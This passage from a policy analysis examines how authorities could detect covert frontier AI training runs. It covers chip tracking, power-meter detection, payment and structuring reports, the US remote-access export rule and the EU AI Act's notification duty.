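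The division can also change. SpaceX has begun renting out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which should create rental records for chips that previously had none. Ownership of AI chips has also become more concentrated: according to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. That makes it easier to know whom to ask about most chips. But Epoch AI can list the owners of a significant minority only as "Other", and a developer in that group could have a few thousand chips without appearing in any public estimate.

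If a developer bought 5,000 chips for drug research in 2025, it could use them for a covert training run in 2027, and the only new payments would be for things like electricity and staff. The authority would at least learn from a report of the original purchase that the chips exist, but not when the training began.

When an integrated company such as Google supplies chips to its own AI developer, it may record an internal charge, but no bank has to move any money. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI work. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of treating such companies as compute providers, so that they would monitor their own use and keep records. They think this would probably need new legal authority. The company would also be reporting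 on itself, which has the same weakness as relying on developers' declarations.

A provider can also supply compute that the developer does not pay for. Before 2026, Microsoft used its own computing capacity to sell access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI received 20 per cent of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity may have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own rented fleet. The work was inference, but a provider could supply chips for training on similar terms, or through credits and equity deals. It would still know how many chips it had supplied and for how long, so the reporting duty should depend on the capacity delivered, whether or not the provider receives a payment.

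State projects would be the hardest to detect. A government could train a model in a military data centre, on chips it already owns, with money from its own treasury. No commercial provider or foreign bank would be involved, and any domestic institution that noticed would answer to the same government. Payment reports might still reveal that the state had bought foreign chips, but not if it makes its own.

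### Signals that do not depend on payment

Inspectors could track the location of chips even when nobody pays to use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, using owners' declarations, site visits or factory monitoring. They would then make sure the chips stayed there, using security cameras or, eventually, location verification built into the chips. The argument for this approach is that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Site visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and would work equally well for rented chips, Google's own chips and, if the government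 consented, chips owned by a state.

Satellites and electricity records could help find undeclared data centres. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because chips produce a lot of heat. But an operator could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity use would be less conspicuous. Smaller sites would also be hard to identify. Epoch AI estimates that each H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including the rest of the server equipment, so the young company's chips draw about 7.3 megawatts. In 2023, Heim and Egan cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them without many AI chips.

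People who work on a covert run know about it regardless of who owns the chips. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. An operator can keep the team small or prevent employees from contacting the authority, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. Employee reports are arguably the best available way to detect covert training by a company that uses its own chips, though nobody can predict when an employee will come forward.

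Counters built into chips could eventually measure training compute directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip makers would need eighteen months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

### Detecting training from a data centre's power

A power meter could provide evidence of training much sooner, and it does not depend on the operator's honesty. In the main simulations in Kimpson and colleagues' October 2026 study, one large job takes 90 per cent of the power used for AI, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. They simulated the large job as training 200 times and as inference 200 times, recording five minutes each time. Training makes the power rise and fall about once a second. In the simulations, inference also causes large fluctuations, but without a regular rhythm.

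The rhythm of training can drift, because a single slow or overheated chip delays all the others. The detector therefore divides the five minutes into overlapping sixteen-second frames, finds the frequencies that stand out in each, and looks for a strong one that changes only gradually from frame to frame. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught essentially every undisguised run with low or moderate drift, and 96 per cent of those with the largest drift in the study. A simpler test for a single fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift.

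With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording, a data centre with no large training run would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the recordings into a single test of each run, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The test detected 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day when the runs used the best disguise the researchers found. Waiting longer would not have helped much, because in 25 of the 200 disguised runs the evidence did not, on average, build up over time.

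If the meter takes one reading a second instead of two, detection of undisguised runs falls to 33 per cent. The meter may also need to be close to the chips being monitored, since a cloud provider's building can serve many customers. The detector caught every run that used at least a fifth of the building's AI power, the smallest share that Kimpson and colleagues tested. The young company's 7.3 megawatts would be a fifth of the AI power in a building that used about 36 megawatts for AI. If the building used more, the authority might need to meter the company's racks separately.

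An alarm shows only that power use has a rhythm like that of training. Processing a large batch of stored questions or the power controls on the chips can produce a similar rhythm, and either could cast suspicion on an innocent operator. The detector also cannot measure how much compute a run uses, so an authority could not tell whether the run was above the legal threshold. An operator could hide the rhythm by installing batteries that smooth out the power, unless the authority put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

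Published measurements support the training part of the simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a working service, so the false-alarm rate is especially uncertain. They plan to test the method on real hardware with many chips. Even if it works there, an authority can only put a meter on a data centre it already knows about. To find the data centre, it would still need a register of chips, a report from a provider or a tip from an employee.

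## Which rules already require reports of this kind?

Several laws and proposals have called for companies to report on large-scale AI computing, but none was written to track payments. The four closest to doing so differ mainly in who has to report.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers and owners of computing clusters, to the US government | Training above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | No, revoked in January 2025 |
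| US Commerce Department proposal (2024) | Cloud providers, to the Commerce Department | A foreign customer's large training run | No, apparently never made final |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | Chip exporters and overseas data centres, to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Certain chip shipments, or large amounts of computing for companies from China and other restricted countries | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
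| EU AI Act (2024) | Developers, to the European Commission | A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Yes, since August 2025 |

### The revoked order and the proposal for cloud providers

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to report their training plans, the security around the model, who held its weights, and the results of safety tests.

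The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, even if they weren't training anything. This duty was the more useful one for finding covert runs, because it didn't rely on a developer to admit to one. But it applied only to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, which takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak or 51,000 at their 8-bit peak. The young company's 5,000 chips would have been far below this threshold. The order also didn't require cluster owners to list their tenants.

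In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn these duties into quarterly reporting requirements. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal came much closer to a compute-payment report. American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, would have had to identify every foreign customer. They would have recorded the customer's name, address, beneficial owners and IP addresses, along with the means and source of its payments, including the bank account or card number. If a provider knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, it would have had fifteen days to report the transaction. The report would have covered the training run's estimated number of operations, its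 expected start and end dates, and the chips.

An authority with those reports could have linked a bank account to a training run, which no current rule allows it to do routinely. But it would not have known how much the customer paid. American customers were also exempt, so the provider would not have had to file a report on the young company if it was American.

The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. It rested on two executive orders, and Trump revoked only Biden's. The duty to report training runs came from that order and would need a new legal basis. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could probably revive them without a new order.

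### What the November 2026 rule controls

The main US rule now in force is an export control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from using American chips in foreign data centres to train advanced models. US law already restricted sales of the chips to these companies, but they could still rent them in a third country.

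The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and eighteen others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS decides on licence applications case by case.

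Where a customer comes from therefore matters more than how it uses the chips. Running a finished model for users counts towards the limit, just as training does. The exception is computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users of online shops and social media.

The rule also applies when the chips stay where they are. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips lawfully and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. The data centre needs this licence even if it had no part in the original export.

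Companies also can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a data centre whose unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or supplies models to it. If the young company were based in Singapore and training a model for a Chinese developer, its provider would need to know this. A bank would be unlikely to discover it from three transfers of $9 million.

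### Converting 12 million TPP into chips

The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, a measure that US export rules use to compare chips. For a single chip,

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × the length in bits of the numbers it processes

when each multiply-accumulate operation counts as two operations. The H100's 16-bit peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,824. At 8 bits, the chip is about twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. TPP therefore avoids the uncertainty about number formats that affects estimates in FLOP.

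Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual values, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note. Dividing 12 million by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a data centre exceeds the limit once it gives restricted companies access to 759 H100s. TechCrunch gives a figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA repeats. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Assuming a B200 has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, its TPP is 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit.

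This limit is low for frontier training. Renting 758 H100s for ninety days costs about $4.1 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. The young company's 5,000 chips total 79 million TPP, more than six times the limit, so if the company had a Chinese parent, a foreign data centre would need a licence to serve it.

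However, the formula measures capacity and does not account for how long the chips are used. A restricted company could use 700 H100s for two years without reaching 12 million TPP. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would accumulate about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the EU's threshold. Few developers would want to wait two years for a model, but the example shows why a capacity limit and a limit on total training compute cover different customers.

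Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must also add together the capacity used by different restricted customers at the same site. For example, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 500 H100s would have about 7.9 million TPP each, but 15.8 million together.

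Another control can apply below 12 million TPP. BIS says its older restrictions already covered chips exported on behalf of a restricted company, including cases where that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and a Chinese company uses 600 of them, the company is using only 9.5 million TPP but still exceeds half of the data centre's computing. BIS advises suppliers who broke these restrictions to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable, so some companies may decide they have nothing to disclose.

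### What BIS receives, and what stays with companies

The regular reports under the rule cover chip shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports under a new section of the export regulations.

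For example, an exporter could send 2,000 H100s to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but would have to include them in a monthly report. If a Malaysian company owned the data centre, the exporter would need a licence instead. BIS should learn about the chips in both cases. But if the American cloud company later rents them to the young company, the exporter makes no new shipment and has no reason to report the rental. The monthly reports can therefore help BIS track hardware in five countries, but they cannot show who is using it.

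A supplier that relies on the exception for recommender systems must file a separate report online with BIS. This is the only part of the rule that requires anyone to report what the computing is for. Under the exception, the data centre must provide the computing exclusively for systems that rank, filter or suggest things to users. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. A restricted company could still claim to be ranking videos while it trained a language model, and no one could detect the lie from the report without checking the workload.

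Licence applications should give BIS better information about large restricted customers, since it has to judge each case. But the most detailed records will probably stay with private companies. The rule requires a supplier to obtain information about the data centre's identity checks and be able to give it to BIS. That includes whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers shipping without a licence must warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

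A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking about restricted use. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use until the supplier resolves the doubt. This gives suppliers a much stronger incentive to investigate than a general duty to report suspicious customers would. A chip seller that previously had little reason to follow its products after the sale could now break the law by accepting an evasive answer.

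Data centres will also have a lot to count, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advise them to find a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. An operator that does this properly will have a list of its customers, their owners and the capacity each customer rents. Adding prices and dates would give it most of a compute-payment report, but the rule does not require it to record what each customer paid or to send the list to BIS every month.

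Earlier in 2026, BIS had already used identity checks in a similar way in its conditions for licensing certain chip exports to China. According to the Federal Register, the final recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The recipient must therefore monitor its own customers, although the exporter is the one that needs the licence.

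### Transition periods

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime. The earlier rules still apply to some shipments that were already on their way, provided they arrive by 19 December.

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by that date is not enough. A data centre that applies in December could still have to choose in February between cutting off a customer and risking its supply of chips.

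The rule does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP, the limit used elsewhere in the rule. It is less clear whether smaller arrangements count. The deadline should still produce a burst of useful information, because operators with large Chinese customers will have to identify themselves to BIS or end the contracts.

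### Does BIS have the authority?

The legal dispute is about whether renting out a chip's computing power counts as transferring the chip. BIS used to advise that it did not, because a company that provided computing capacity was supplying a service, not shipping or transmitting hardware, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice, which the cloud industry has widely relied on.

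BIS calls the rule a logical extension of its existing controls, and its argument has some merit. US export law still applies to the chips once they are abroad, and already restricts what their holders may do with them. A data centre that lets a Chinese developer use its chips has changed their end use, even if the chips stay where they are. But BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access. WilmerHale take this as a sign that BIS thought it needed Congress to change the law, and a company challenging the rule in court would surely argue the same.

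The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal when WilmerHale published its analysis on 18 November 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. The rule is binding without the act, but the act would make it easier to defend in court.

The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this as evidence of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. Although FinCEN is part of the Treasury, the rule imposes due-diligence duties on data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters, not on banks.

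### Malaysia's missing records

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, as quoted in The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The government wants the names for a public registry, and customs officials want to check whether anyone ships the equipment elsewhere.

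According to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), the lack of proper customer records is making it hard for Malaysia to enforce the new US rules. The Vanguard USA reports that the minister also said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Those disclosures would help locate chips that a developer already owns, which payment reports would miss, but they would not name the companies renting the chips.

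The request also points to a problem with comparing bank reports with customs data. The comparison requires customs officials to know which servers contain advanced AI chips and who is importing them, and in Malaysia they apparently don't. If a bank reported a $150 million payment to a server maker, the authority would have no reliable import record to compare it with.

Banks have their own reasons to ask about a data centre's customers, even though the US rule does not require them to. A bank may have lent money to a data centre because the data centre had a long contract with a Chinese company. If the licence doesn't arrive by 17 February, the data centre could lose the income it needs to repay the loan. The bank would therefore want to know who owns the customer, how much capacity it rents, and whether it rents on behalf of someone else.

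An authority looking for covert training would ask many of these questions too, but a loan officer would ask them to assess the borrower's income and would put the answers in a loan file. A US bank that suspected someone of evading export controls could still file a suspicious-activity report with the key term from 2023.

### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act regulates the developer directly, whatever its nationality. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of when the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will.

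A developer therefore often has to notify the Commission before training ends. The reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that training takes considerable planning, including reserving computing resources in advance, so the developer can know that it will cross the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, the young company would use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it planned to sell the model in the EU, it should know from its rental contract that it has to notify the Commission.

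The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer must also keep technical documentation of the computing resources and training time, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. An official could use the stated chips and hours to check whether the FLOP figure is plausible, but neither duty requires the developer to hand over its cloud bills.

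If a developer doesn't report a model, the Commission can place it in the systemic-risk category on its own initiative once it learns that the model exists. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model it suspects of posing such risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A startup without revenue would face a maximum fine of €15 million, which is substantial but less than the $27 million it spent on chips.

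All of these powers work best once the Commission knows about the model. The Act does not require cloud companies to report large training runs or banks to report payments for computing. The EU collects records of cross-border payments in a central database called CESOP, but it uses them to look for VAT fraud.

The Act is also harder to enforce when the data centre is outside the EU. It covers a developer anywhere in the world that places a model on the EU market, and a developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. The Commission can therefore ask an American developer how much compute it used in Virginia. But the Act lets the Commission request documents only from the model's developer, not from the company that owns the data centre. If the developer lies, the Commission may need help from American authorities to obtain that company's records. A developer that never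 offers its model in the EU may not have to notify the Commission at all, even of a training run far above 10^25 FLOP.

### The runs that these rules miss

Suppose the young company is American, rents its 5,000 H100s in Virginia, and keeps the finished model to itself. None of the rules in the table that are now in force would require anyone to report the run, because the company has no restricted owner, the chips stay in the United States, and the model never reaches the EU market. Even if the company rented twenty times as many chips for $540 million, it would have nothing to file under the US remote-access rule or the EU's notification duty.

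The US rule also does not cover most of the largest developers. All five companies in Epoch AI's estimate of leading developers' compute are American or have an American parent, so none of them counts as a restricted company. Monthly reports may cover some of the chips they use in Malaysia or Brazil, but will not separate one training run from another.

Even a restricted company might avoid the rule by renting in the United States. BIS describes the rule as a control on foreign data centres, and US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. A Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia therefore appears to fall outside the rule. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer and report any large training run.

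No rule in the table creates a general register of compute payments. The US rule comes closest to producing the right records, because foreign data centres now have to find out who owns their customers and how much capacity restricted companies use. To use those records to find covert runs, a government would have to track the capacity used by every large customer, include domestic data centres, and add the dates and amounts of payments. It would also need a list of declared training runs to compare them with. The United States required such declarations under Executive Order 14110 but no longer does.

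## Can the reports reveal a training run divided among several providers?

Suppose a law requires developers to declare any training run of 10^26 FLOP or more, as the revoked US order did, and four cloud providers each receive five payments of $7 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, each payment buys 3.5 million hours on H100s, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. The twenty payments total $140 million and buy enough compute to reach 10^26 FLOP. If one developer made all of them, it has bought enough compute for a run that it must declare, but no single payment would reveal this.

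Banks call this problem structuring, and the rules they follow show how much an authority must know before it can add payments together.

### How banks add up linked payments

eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, forbids customers to divide their cash to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule, whether they use one bank or several. The definition of structuring is broad. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, it covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the reporting rules. A customer who deposits $6,000 at each of three banks can therefore break the law even though no bank receives more than $10,000.

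A bank cannot tell a customer's purpose from the deposit amounts alone. FFIEC gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume this is structuring, because the customer might run a busy restaurant. It may need to look at the account's history and what else it knows about the customer.

The duty to add up transactions is narrower than the ban on dividing them. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. It must count all its domestic branches together, but it doesn't have to include other banks or add Monday's deposit to Wednesday's. To catch cash divided across days or banks, an employee has to notice the pattern and file a suspicious-activity report. Structuring is among the suspected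 crimes that banks report most, but those reports don't show how much structuring the banks missed.

Banks also have to decide which customers count as the same person. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells them to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set this presumption aside if the facts suggest the companies aren't independent, for example if they share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays another's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and constantly mix their funds. If one deposits $6,000 in cash and the other deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank must report a cash deposit of $11,000 and name both companies.

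A compute provider is more like an ordinary business than a bank, and ordinary businesses have a similar duty. Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.330 Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013) requires a business to report receiving more than that amount in cash, whether in one transaction or in two or more related ones. Customers don't pay for 3.5 million chip-hours in cash, but a rule for compute could also add related transactions together.

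### What a single provider can see

In the example, each provider has sold 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. This is below the 50 per cent at which Egan and Heim suggest a first warning. Any two of the payments would cover enough compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so under that threshold each provider could find the problem in its own accounts. How much a provider can discover alone therefore depends on how large the threshold is compared with each provider's share of the training run.

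If five different companies made the five payments, the provider may not know that the payments are connected. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for recognising when one entity poses as several customers, which they think providers probably already do to enforce their terms and conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends the more suspicious assumption that a provider's customers may all be working for a single actor.

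Because a provider cannot search its competitors' accounts, Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to identify customers who buy compute from several of them. US antitrust law may restrict this, so Egan and Heim also recommend official guidance and, if necessary, legal protection from Congress. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission set an encouraging precedent in cybersecurity when they said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers could also use encrypted matching to find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

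A customer can also rent in several countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. Financial authorities can handle this through the Egmont Group, which in 2023 connected 166 national units that collect and share financial intelligence. Egan and Heim found no established bodies for policing access to cloud compute, and suggested an intergovernmental organisation to share information about risks.

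### Seferis and Fist's five assumptions

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a method for finding divided runs. The method is meant to work whether a developer runs the parts one after another, runs them at the same time, or disguises training as something else. It builds on the work of Heim and colleagues, including Fist, and depends on five assumptions.

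| Assumption | Reason given | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training | The chips and data centres are very expensive | Smaller providers could supply part of a run |
| Providers can record hardware, hours, network traffic and chip activity without reading code or data | They already collect most of this | Only some collect detailed readings from the chips |
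| Providers can identify their customers | They already hold names, billing details and IP addresses | Customers can falsify much of this |
| Providers can report large workloads to one another or to a regulator | The data exist, and few companies would have to exchange them | No current rule requires it for all large customers |
| A developer wants its model within about eighteen months | A slower project would fall behind the state of the art | The limit depends on how fast the field advances |

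The precise number of providers matters more for reporting than Seferis and Fist suggest when they say it is not significant. A provider needs only about 1,620 H100s to deliver 5 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, while the whole run would take about 32,400. An authority that collected reports only from providers large enough for the whole run could miss the parts done by smaller ones.

Frontier training typically takes about 100 days. If detection forces a developer to spread a run over three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider the result "effectively safe", because by then other models will have overtaken it and the authorities will have had time to respond. Their method is therefore meant to prevent fast, secret training of frontier models, and could miss a very slow run.

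### Classifying each workload

The first algorithm sorts workloads, meaning the separate computing tasks that customers run, into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". It begins with the customer's own declaration. If the customer says that the workload is training, the algorithm accepts this. Otherwise, it compares the workload with three levels:

- C, the total number of operations;
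- R, the number of operations per second;
- B, the bandwidth between machines, or how much data they can exchange each second.

A workload that reaches all three levels counts as training, one that reaches one or two counts as potentially training, and one that reaches none counts as non-training. Bandwidth is included because the chips in a conventional large run constantly exchange results. Seferis and Fist would set B near the speed of the best connections between AI chips.

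The legal threshold in the example is 10^26 operations, but the suggested value of C for this first step is 10^24. If C were also 10^26, all twenty rentals in the example would fall far below it, and the second algorithm might have nothing to add up. At 10^24, each rental is five times C and goes on to the second algorithm. C has to be low because this step screens for possible parts of a run, and at 10^24 it would still catch a part as small as a hundredth of a run at the legal threshold.

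R has no fixed value, but Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that a developer staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, R would be between 0.8 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,000 to 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The young company from the earlier sections, with 5,000 chips, would exceed R on the first day.

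Both algorithms use the same R and B, on the reasoning that speed and bandwidth do not accumulate as total operations do. This is true of parts that run one after another, but the speeds of parts that run at the same time add up, so several fairly slow workloads can together make a fast one. The first algorithm then has to detect these workloads through C or B.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer disguising a training run can add fake activity to the workload but cannot reduce the compute, speed and bandwidth that the training needs. The argument is strongest for compute and speed, because a provider can estimate both from the chips and hours on the bill, which a customer can hardly alter. It is weaker for bandwidth, because the bandwidth needed depends on the training method.

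### Adding the workloads together

The second algorithm takes one customer's workloads and looks for combinations that might be a single run. It considers every interval between the start of the customer's earliest workload and the end of its latest. Within each interval, it selects the workloads that the first algorithm flagged and makes three calculations:

1. It adds up the operations of workloads that ran one after another and divides the total by their combined duration to get a speed.
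2. It does the same for workloads that ran in parallel, but only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
3. It combines the sequential workloads with the parallel ones that exchanged data.

C is now the legal threshold, 10^26. If any combination reaches either C or R, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the size of frontier models by the number of times training updates them, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

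Suppose the twenty rentals run one after another for twenty-five days each. Each needs about 5,800 H100s, and the whole run takes a little over sixteen months. The total reaches 10^26 only at the end of the twentieth rental, when training is finished. But 5,800 chips are more than twice the number R allows, so the algorithm marks the customer during the first rental. Dividing the run this way does not help the developer, because any run of this size that finishes within three years must exceed R on average.

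If the rentals all run at the same time for ninety days, each uses about 1,620 chips and stays below R. Their combined speed is at least twelve times R, but the algorithm adds them together only if it detects enough data moving between them. To identify this run, the authority would need traffic records from all four providers as well as their bills.

### Linking accounts to one owner

In both cases, the authority must already know that the twenty rentals belong to one customer. The second algorithm starts with a customer's identifier, and Seferis and Fist do not explain how to establish that several accounts have the same owner. They suggest reporting customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy, but the authority could match records across providers only if every provider used the same identifier for the same beneficial owner.

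Without those links, an authority can learn very little from the totals. If 200 unrelated companies each bought 5 × 10^24 FLOP, any twenty of them would together reach 10^26 FLOP, and there are about 1.6 × 10^27 ways to choose twenty companies from 200. An authority could not inspect all 200 companies just because some of them might be cooperating.

Grouping companies by beneficial owner is a sensible place to start, and the identity checks in Egan and Heim's scheme would identify those owners. A compute authority probably shouldn't copy FinCEN's presumption that companies with a common owner are independent. That presumption spares banks from combining the cash of many ordinary businesses that share an owner. Far fewer owners rent millions of dollars' worth of AI chips, so the authority could reasonably presume the opposite and add their companies' payments together unless the companies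 show that they operate separately.

Ownership papers can be incomplete or false, and bank records could supply evidence that providers lack. If twenty companies with no directors in common each received $7 million from the same account shortly before paying for chips, the transfers would be good evidence of a link, though not conclusive, because an investment fund might finance twenty unrelated start-ups. FinCEN's other signs, such as shared staff and addresses, would help to show whether the companies were connected. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest enhanced checks like those banks use in high-risk cases, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners.

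### How far the evidence goes

Seferis and Fist support their method with reasoned scenarios and report no trial on a provider's records, no simulation and no error rate. They acknowledge that the workload data some providers have published do not represent frontier training, so a proper test would need records that only the providers can supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that workload classifiers become less accurate when training is spread across providers. The simple levels in the first algorithm may lose less accuracy than a trained classifier does, but nobody has measured this.

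The method also flags some innocent customers by design. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect them than miss a dangerous run, and they assume that mistaken inspections would be a minor burden because so few companies can afford frontier training. But a company far from the frontier can still exceed R. If it spends about $53 million a year renting 3,000 H100s to run a chatbot, the algorithm will mark it for inspection even if it never trains a model.

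The second algorithm also has no limit on how far back it adds up compute, so a company that rented 1,500 H100s only for inference would stay below R but accumulate 10^26 FLOP in a little over five years. Counting only the past three or four years would prevent that and fit the assumption that a slower run is not worth catching.

An inspection would then have to establish what the workloads were, but Seferis and Fist don't detail how. They cite an estimate that it would take two to four years to build hardware features into AI chips that could prove facts about a customer's code and data without revealing the code or data.

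### What payment records could supply

A compute-payment report would contain some of the information that the algorithms need.

| Information | Source | In a compute-payment report? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the account | Identity checks by the bank or provider | Yes |
| Amount and date | Bank and billing records | Yes |
| Total operations | Chips and hours in the billing records | As an estimate |
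| Operations per second | Number and model of chips in the billing records | As an estimate |
| Bandwidth between machines | Network details in the order, or usage data | No |
| Data exchanged between workloads | Usage data | No |

An authority could link the payments and put them in order using only the bank's part of the report. With the provider's figures for chips and hours, it could also calculate how much compute each owner used in total and how fast. It could not tell whether the rentals were used for the same model.

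An authority could therefore use a simpler method than Seferis and Fist's by adding up all the compute an owner rents, without checking whether the workloads exchanged data. In the example, it would find the full 10^26 FLOP whether the rentals ran one after another or at the same time. It would also flag a large company whose subsidiaries had twenty separate projects, even though the data-exchange test might have cleared that company.

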